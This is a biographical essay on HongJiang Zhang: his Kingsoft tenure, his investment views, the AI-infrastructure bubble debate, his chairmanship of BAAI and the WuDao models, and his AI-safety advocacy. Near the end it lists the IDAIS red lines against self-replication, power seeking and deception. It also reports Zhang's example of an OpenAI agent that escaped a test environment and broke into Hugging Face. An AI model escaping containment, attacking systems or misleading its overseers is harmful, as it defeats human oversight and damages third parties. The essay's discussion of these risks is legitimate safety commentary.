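Lei chose the general direction before Zhang arrived and remained chairman throughout. The games and security businesses had their own heads, and WPS's managers gained a direct stake in their unit through a management buyout in July 2012. Some of the most successful products also predated Zhang's appointment. *JX Online III*, already Kingsoft's main game in 2011, brought in RMB 1,392.8 million in 2016, more than half of all games revenue. The security unit had begun giving away its software before he came, which prepared the way for Cheetah Mobile's advertising business.

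The strongest case for crediting Zhang is in the cloud, where he was chief executive of the subsidiary as well as the group. Kingsoft Cloud's revenue rose about 171% in 2016, and its profit margin improved. It had found customers in games and live video, and was expanding into government and health care. But it was still small. China's cloud market was worth RMB 52 billion that year, according to an estimate by the consultancy iResearch that the South China Morning Post cited. Kingsoft's cloud, office and other businesses together earned less than 2.5% of that amount, so the cloud's share was smaller still. (The newspaper describes the 99% growth of these businesses as a rise in profit, but the company's figures show that it was revenue.)

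As chief executive of the whole group, Zhang also deserves some credit for letting Cheetah Mobile and the games business grow while funding a new business. For the same reason, he shares responsibility for Xunlei and 21Vianet. Kingsoft's filings don't record who argued for which decision, so dividing credit and blame more exactly between him and Lei would be guesswork.

Kingsoft Cloud has since become a separate listed company, trading on Nasdaq under the symbol KC. The business therefore continued after he left, although the listing alone doesn't show whether Kingsoft has recovered its investment.

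Zhang retired on 1 December 2016. Kingsoft's *Retirement of Dr. HongJiang Zhang as Executive Director and Chief Executive Officer* (2016) gives the end of his term as the reason and adds that he had no disagreement with the board. He stayed on as a consultant. There is no direct evidence that the write-downs cost him his job, though the timing might suggest it. The official reason is plausible, since he had served for about five years and Kingsoft gave Zou a five-year term too.

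### Source Code Capital and the 2017 case for AI

In the same month, Zhang became a venture partner at Source Code Capital. A venture partner finds investments for a venture capital firm and advises the companies it invests in, usually without managing the firm. Zhang gave a talk on his view of AI at a company event in 2017, and the firm published it as Zhang (2017), *The Essence of AI and its Opportunities*.

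He argued that the new wave of AI came from large amounts of data, cheap computing power and better algorithms arriving together. Cloud services had given small companies access to that computing power without having to buy their own machines. He thought data might matter even more than algorithms. In face recognition, for example, researchers had once worked with a few hundred photos, while companies now had billions. He knew the earlier period from his own work on Laplacianfaces.

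For investors, he divided the industry into three levels:

- The foundation was computing power and data, which large companies such as Google, Microsoft and Baidu already controlled.
- The technology level consisted of general AI tools. He doubted that a new company could build a platform there without its own data.
- The application level used AI to improve existing industries. Here he saw the best opportunities, especially in industries with plenty of money and a steady supply of new data.

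He also thought AI might not be a winner-takes-all market like the internet, because a company could do well by knowing one industry thoroughly. China had an advantage in both data and trained researchers.

Zhang also told the audience that there were many bubbles in AI, the biggest in company valuations, and that every company now called itself an AI company. He judged these companies by whether they owned useful data and could keep getting more. Toutiao, a Chinese news app that learns what each reader wants to see, easily met this standard, and he predicted it would become a "super intelligent system".

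That test was useful for spotting companies that had only changed their marketing, but less useful for predicting where new companies would emerge. OpenAI and Anthropic later became major AI developers by building general models, although neither began with a large consumer service to supply data like Toutiao's.

Zhang has also had a role at the technical strategy research centre of ByteDance, Toutiao's parent company. The dates of that role are uncertain, and XPeng's otherwise detailed biography of him omits it. If he already held it when he gave the talk, he was not a neutral judge of Toutiao.

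### Advisory work and board seats

In May 2018 Zhang became a senior adviser to Carlyle, an American private equity firm. He also joined several boards as an independent director. An independent director does not run the company, but monitors its managers on behalf of shareholders and reviews deals that could involve a conflict of interest. These are his main posts according to XPeng:

| Organisation | Business | Role | Dates |
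|---|---|---|---|
| Source Code Capital | Venture capital | Venture partner | Since December 2016 |
| Digital China | IT products and services | Independent director | September 2017 to April 2021 |
| Zepp Health | Smart watches | Independent director | Since February 2018 |
| Carlyle | Private equity | Senior adviser | Since May 2018 |
| BabyTree | Website for parents | Independent non-executive director | November 2018 to August 2022 |
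| AAC Technologies | Phone components | Independent non-executive director, and chairman from May 2020 | Since January 2019 |
| XPeng | Electric cars | Independent non-executive director | No starting date given |

XPeng's biography of Zhang is undated, but it must have been written or updated after July 2023 because it includes the end of his time as chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. It shows that he still held the posts marked "since" at that point. Chinese news reports still called him a partner at Source Code Capital in September 2026. His most senior board position is at AAC. At XPeng he chairs the nomination committee and sits on three others, including the audit committee.

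Other accounts add a seat on the board of the payments company Ant Group and a post at WIZ.AI, an AI company in Singapore. Neither appears in XPeng's biography, but that may leave out private companies, since all the directorships in it are at listed ones. The WIZ.AI post is unclear because one page calls him both chairman and adviser. He could be both, but without a company filing to confirm it, "adviser" is the safer description because an adviser, unlike a chairman, has no formal power.

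### Is spending on AI infrastructure a bubble?

At the Inclusion conference in Shanghai on 10 September 2026, Zhang described an economy of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, as a "token economy" (孟 and 张, 2026, *张宏江：智能体经济就是Token经济 好的Token就是新时代“茅台”*). Tokens are the small pieces of text that AI models read and write, and AI companies often charge by the token. He compared good tokens to Moutai, a famous and expensive Chinese liquor.

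新浪科技's *源码资本合伙人张宏江：智能涌现时代，组织层面的“涌现”成核心竞争力* (2026) reports his view that a company's main competitive strength will lie in turning its intellectual property, know-how, customer relationships and products into a model that develops new abilities. This extends his 2017 argument. He still thought a company needs something of its own that rivals can't easily copy, but he no longer looked for it mainly in data.

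Zhang also reportedly believes that spending on AI infrastructure is not a bubble. His token argument would support this, because data centres produce tokens. If customers keep buying more tokens at a good price, the sales will cover the cost of the buildings and chips.

There is evidence of such demand in the third-quarter results of Alphabet, Google's parent company, which 锦缎's *AI泡沫多空大辩论* (2026) analyzed in early November. Alphabet's cloud revenue rose 103% in a year to $30.7 billion, and its cloud operating profit more than tripled. Developers and companies using Google's models through its programming interface were processing nearly 32 billion tokens a minute, over four times as many as a year earlier.

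But the same results show why investors were worried. Alphabet's operations brought in about $42.3 billion in cash during the quarter, about $9.1 billion less than the $51.4 billion or so it spent on capital investment. That spending was 114% higher than a year before. Its long-term debt had risen from $21.6 billion to $125.1 billion in a year. Its shares fell 12% on 28 October, the day of the results.

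Optimists answered that a company has to build a data centre before earning anything from it. Some put the return on the new investment at about 20%, well above the cost of capital. This is a serious argument, but it assumes that lenders and shareholders will keep paying until the returns arrive.

Yang Qinghong challenged that assumption in *AI基建泡沫的边界* (2026), a column for the Chinese business news site Caixin (财新网). He was responding to a rule of thumb that the American magazine *Barron's* drew from the histories of railways, electricity and the internet. In each case, financial risks surfaced only once total investment had reached about 25% of GDP. For today's American economy that would be about $7.5 trillion, which could leave room for another six or seven years of building. Yang pointed out that the US government was reducing its debt when the earlier booms neared that level, which left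 more capital for private companies. Now the government and the AI industry are both borrowing heavily. Six large technology companies together were expected to spend more cash than they brought in during 2026, with a larger gap in 2027.

This is the strongest reply to Zhang because it can be true even if he is right about demand. People may want ever more tokens while some of the companies producing them run out of money. The economist Shao Yu took a similar view at a forum in Qingdao, either two days after Zhang's talk or earlier that week. According to 凤凰网财经's *邵宇：AI泡沫大概率会破，企业如何应对？* (2026), he said that AI might be the biggest bubble in history and would probably burst if capital for computing ran short while American interest rates rose. He added that a bubble also directs resources to an industry that needs them.

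AI shares also fell in China that autumn. In CNA's *Has China's AI bubble burst?* (2026), analysts said the downturn did not necessarily mean trouble for the country's wider AI ambitions. Investors may have paid too much for shares in a sound business, so falling prices don't prove that the data centres are a waste of money. Zhang had warned about valuations in 2017, but his work for a venture capital firm gives him a financial interest in continued investment in AI. Even if demand for tokens is high, it is still unclear who will pay for the building in the meantime, as Yang asked.

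## Founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, and warnings about AI risk (from 2018)

In December 2018, two years after leaving Kingsoft, Zhang became the first chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI, 智源研究院), a non-profit institute for basic AI research. The government initiated the institute, although Yicai Global's *Far Greater Priority Should be Given to AI Security, Insider Says* (2026) credits Zhang with founding it. Beijing's science and technology commission and the Haidian district government set it up with support from the national science ministry, according to *Dispatch from the Beijing Academy of AI Conference (BAAI) 2019* (2019), an issue of researcher Jeff Ding's newsletter ChinAI.

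The science minister and the mayor of Beijing attended the academy's opening on 14 November 2018. Huang Tiejun, a computer scientist at Peking University, became its first director, according to the university's report *Professor Huang Tiejun becomes the first dean* (Deng, 2018). Zhang's term began in December, according to XPeng. It is therefore fair to call him the founding chairman, but calling him the founder gives him too much credit.

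### Who paid for BAAI and who ran it

BAAI was the centrepiece of the Zhiyuan Action Plan, Beijing's local response to a 2017 national plan for AI. DigiChina's *AI Politics Is Local* (2020) describes an institute where universities and companies would work together, using government money and data. Its backers included Peking University, Tsinghua University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Baidu, ByteDance and Xiaomi. Zhang had worked in both research and business, and Lei Jun, Xiaomi's co-founder, had been his chairman at Kingsoft. This background made him a natural choice, though it doesn't prove who chose him.

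The city treats BAAI as a "new-type" research institution, the third it has built, after centres for brain science and quantum information. According to the Chinese news site Huanqiu, Huang said BAAI followed trial rules that Beijing issued for such institutions in 2018, and was using them to experiment with new ways of supporting researchers.

Zhang's Chinese title, 理事长, means the head of a council, or governing board. At Chinese institutes of this type, the council normally approves the strategy and oversees the director (院长, often translated as "dean" in English sources), who runs the institute day to day. The public record of BAAI's first year fits this division. Huang presented the institute's programme for scholars and reported on its progress at the first annual conference.

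### Scholars, principles and a conference

The scholars programme was meant to support 300 leading AI researchers over three years. Each would get about $71,000 a year, or roughly $21 million a year for all 300. Huang said they could work on whatever they liked, except topics on an unpublished list. Of the first 65, only four worked in the private sector, according to DigiChina.

Ding doubted that BAAI was adding much to technical research. Huang had presented Objects365, a collection of labelled pictures for training software to find objects, as a BAAI release and the largest of its kind in the world. But the paper introducing it came from the company Megvii, whose chief scientist was the supervising author. Ding also wondered why companies needed BAAI to set up joint laboratories when they could work directly with a university. He made an exception for BAAI's work on ethics and safety.

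The Beijing Municipal Government later said that BAAI had helped publish more than 1,470 papers in its first three years and had obtained 44 patents. The paper count isn't enough to answer Ding's question, because the scholars kept their university posts and might have written many of the papers without BAAI.

In May 2019 BAAI published the Beijing AI Principles, on how people should develop, use and govern AI. They were among the first such guidelines from a Chinese organisation with government backing. They recommended that developers control risks and respect privacy, that countries cooperate to avoid a harmful race, and that research continue on the risks of superintelligence, a subject Zhang became known for raising four years later. DigiChina thought the principles could shape later Chinese regulation but called them vague. Zeng Yi, who headed BAAI's centre for AI ethics and safety,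 led the team that wrote them, so they reflect what the institute supported under Zhang and only indirectly his own views.

BAAI's annual conference began in 2019 with about 1,500 people, including more than 100 experts from seven countries. As it grew, Chinese researchers nicknamed it the "AI Spring Festival Gala", after the country's most-watched television show. 闫 (2026) reported in *Turing Award winners speak at Beijing AI conference* that by June 2026 it had attracted more than 600,000 registrations and a dozen winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. The conference probably benefited more than any other BAAI activity from Zhang's international contacts.

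### The WuDao models

WuDao was BAAI's best answer to the doubts about its technical work. Tang Jie, a computer science professor at Tsinghua, led the project, which began in 2020. BAAI announced the first version in early 2021 and WuDao 2.0 at the end of May. The second version handled text and images, and was trained on 4.9 terabytes of data. It had 1.75 trillion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts during training, compared with 175 billion for OpenAI's GPT-3, the best-known language model of the time.

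The tenfold difference is misleading because the two models used their parameters differently. GPT-3 was a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token of text. WuDao 2.0 was a mixture-of-experts model. Some of its layers contained many small networks, called experts, and a further small network, the gate, that chose which of them to use for each token. If $x$ is the list of numbers that represents a token inside the model, the output of such a layer is

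$$y=\sum_{i\in K(x)}g_i(x)\,E_i(x)$$

where $K(x)$ is the small set of experts that the gate has picked, $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$, and $g_i(x)$ is the weight that the gate gives it.

Suppose a small model has 16 experts with 100 million parameters each, plus 200 million parameters that every token uses, for a total of 1.8 billion. For one token, the gate selects experts 3 and 11, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. The model adds 0.7 times the output of expert 3 to 0.3 times the output of expert 11, and doesn't run the other 14. It therefore uses 400 million parameters for that token, or 22% of the total. Adding another 16 experts would nearly double the size of the model without adding much computation per token.

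Storing and training a network as large as WuDao across many machines was an achievement, but its size did not mean that it used ten times as much computation per word as GPT-3. Google had announced a mixture-of-experts model with about 1.6 trillion parameters in January 2021, so WuDao was less than 10% larger than the largest comparable model.

Later models made the total parameter count that BAAI had advertised look even less important. In 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla, a dense model with 70 billion parameters, outperformed several much larger models because it had trained on far more text for its size. The mixture-of-experts design that BAAI had chosen remained useful. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, uses the same approach, with 671 billion parameters in total and 37 billion, about 5.5%, active for each token.

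Zhang's role was to chair the institute that funded and organised the work. Tang and his colleagues designed and trained the WuDao models, so there is no good reason to list them among Zhang's own research.

### When he stepped down

XPeng says Zhang's chairmanship ended in July 2023. Three later or undated descriptions seem to contradict this, but they are weak evidence.

- The website of a Singapore government conference on AI has "Chairman" of BAAI under his name in December 2023. The biography below it is more exact and makes him chairman of BAAI's academic advisory committee, which is a different post.
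- Zepp Health's *Company Profile* also has him as BAAI's chairman, but still lists his seat on the board of Digital China, which he gave up in April 2021. The text is evidently out of date.
- Yicai Global wrote in September 2026 that he "still serves as its founding chairman". Yicai's longer Chinese version of the same interview simply calls him the founding chairman, a title he can keep for life. "Still serves" probably came in with the English version.

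Huang had succeeded Zhang as chairman by March 2024, and by that May Asia Tech x Singapore's *Dr Zhang Hongjiang* (2024) described Zhang's chairmanship in the past tense. July 2023 remains the best date for when he stepped down, though one filing leaves a little doubt about the month. AAC Technologies, whose board Zhang chairs, reported in its *Interim Report 2023* (2023) that there were no changes in its directors' details that it had to disclose. But AAC may not have considered a post at an unlisted non-profit important enough to mention. Zhang kept an advisory role at BAAI for at least some months after July 2023.

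### From Sam Altman to the red lines

In 2017 Zhang had presented AI to investors mainly as a business opportunity. His public turn to safety came in the last weeks of his chairmanship, at the BAAI conference of 9–11 June 2023. China Policy's *Beijing Academy of AI annual conference* reports that AI risk was a particular focus that year and that the speakers included the safety advocates Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, spoke by video link and then took questions from Zhang. Altman said that making advanced AI safe would need the best minds from around the world, including China's. Because Zhang was the interviewer, the conversation is better evidence of whom he wanted a Chinese audience to hear than of his own position.

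That autumn he attended the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), meetings where Chinese and Western scientists issue joint statements. It took place at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. Ya-Qin Zhang, his former colleague at Microsoft, was one of the conveners. The participants asked leading AI developers to spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety.

The second meeting was in Beijing in March 2024, and BAAI helped to host it. The scientists there agreed on five red lines, things that no AI system should ever do or be able to do:

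| Red line | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| Autonomous replication or improvement | Copying or improving itself without explicit human approval and help |
| Power seeking | Acting to increase its own power and influence unduly |
| Help with weapons | Making it substantially easier to design weapons of mass destruction |
| Cyberattacks | Carrying out attacks on its own that cause serious financial loss or similar harm |
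| Deception | Consistently misleading its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other lines |

The other four bans depend on the ban on deception, because passing a safety test proves very little if a model can hide its abilities.

Yicai's Chinese version credits Zhang with drafting and signing the statement with Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other scientists. This shows that he took part, but not which passages he wrote. He probably also helped bring the meeting to Beijing, given his position at the host institute. The dialogues continued in Venice in September 2024 and in Shanghai in July 2025, where the participants paid more attention to how to check that countries and companies respected such limits.

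The red lines leave room for a good deal of research. "AI self-evolution" was a topic at BAAI's conference in June 2026, where Andrew Barto, a Turing Award winner, said that his field would be central to building self-improving systems. Such work doesn't cross the first red line as long as people approve and assist each step, but ordinary research now comes close to it.

### What worried him in September 2026

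Zhang set out his views most fully in an interview with Yicai at the FutureChina Global Forum in Singapore on 24 September 2026. He distinguished three sources of harm: bad people misusing a model, developers building one with bad intentions, and a model built with good intentions causing unexpected damage while carrying out a task. He feared the last most, because the model can plan its own behaviour without recognising the danger.

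His example was an OpenAI agent that had escaped from a closed test environment in July 2026 and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. He thought AI might already have crossed some of the red lines. The incident best fits the red line on cyberattacks, but that line covers only attacks that cause serious harm, and Zhang said the amount of harm was not what made the event important. His example is therefore stronger as a warning that a model can attack others without anyone intending it than as proof that AI has crossed a red line.

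He also thought that models with open weights, which anyone can download and modify, carried a higher risk of misuse than closed ones. This is a notable thing for him to say, because many of the leading Chinese models are open. He expected agents to gain longer memories and the ability to improve themselves, and thought that both would add to the danger. (The printed Chinese has "self-purify", almost certainly a slip for the similar-sounding "self-evolve".)

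His argument from intelligence was looser. A general model had won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad without special training, and he found the combination of an IQ above 140 and vast knowledge frightening. But IQ tests are designed for people, and skill at mathematics doesn't show how a model will use it. He was much calmer about some mathematicians' fear that AI would spoil their field, and compared AI to the computers that had freed researchers from laborious calculations. He also said that today's models were not yet that "crazy", but that the speed of improvement worried researchers.

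Zhang wanted more money and effort to go into testing whether models are safe and reliable, and less emphasis on making them more capable. He recalled a Berkeley professor asking the Oxford meeting what share of research spending on nuclear power plants goes to safety. In the interview, the journalist guessed 95%, and Zhang gave no figure of his own. Yicai Global turned this exchange into a statement that most such research money now goes to safety.

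The comparison with nuclear power works without an exact number, since an accident like Chernobyl can do damage for decades and engineers therefore put safety first. The comparison is less useful for setting a budget. Nuclear power is a mature technology with a few well-understood ways to fail, while nobody has a complete list of the ways an advanced AI model could fail. It is also hard to say what counts as AI safety research, because work that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product.

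### Verification, rivalry and his own interests

Zhang does not think that countries or companies will restrain themselves, so he wants international coordination and supervision. He has described the main difficulty, which is checking compliance. Nuclear tests and facilities leave physical traces that satellites and earthquake sensors can detect, whereas an AI model is software. A few state bodies also control most nuclear testing, while many private companies are developing advanced AI and competing for profit and market power.

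He may have overstated the contrast a little. Training the largest models takes huge data centres full of specialised chips, and these centres are visible from space and use a lot of electricity. The scientists in Beijing proposed that governments register large training runs, which would rely on the centres being easy to detect. But an inspector can't tell from outside what a data centre is computing, and someone can copy a finished model onto a few disks. Registration could show who is able to build a dangerous model, but not whether the finished model deceives its testers.

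Weak checks make rivalry between states worse. Suppose a government would gain 10 units of benefit from secretly training a forbidden model and lose 40 if caught. The expected gain from cheating exceeds the expected loss whenever the chance of getting caught is below 25%. Each government knows the other can make the same calculation, so even one that would prefer to keep the agreement has a reason to break it.

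Zhang accepted that if one country stops, another will catch up, but he replied that national interests should give way when humanity's survival is at risk, and that zero-sum thinking about such a technology is short-sighted. In the example, the forbidden model would also endanger the country that built it. If the government counts that danger as a loss of 8, the benefit of cheating falls from 10 to 2, and a 5% chance of getting caught is enough to deter it. The argument can therefore make up for poor verification, but only with governments that believe in the danger. Yicai's Chinese version notes that Donald Trump had repeatedly called slowing AI down a scam. Zhang answered that such disagreements were normal, which doesn't explain how to win over a government that rejects the premise.

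The investment firms and several of the companies Zhang works for stand to gain from progress in AI. AAC Technologies' *Annual Report 2025* confirms that he is a director of one of them, Ant Group. Strict limits could cost those companies money, so his interests are not a good reason to dismiss his warnings, but they are a reason to look at what he leaves out. In the same interview he defended building data centres rapidly, which will also make more powerful models possible. He asked for more testing and for international supervision, but did not say which models companies should refuse to build, or who should have the power to stop them.
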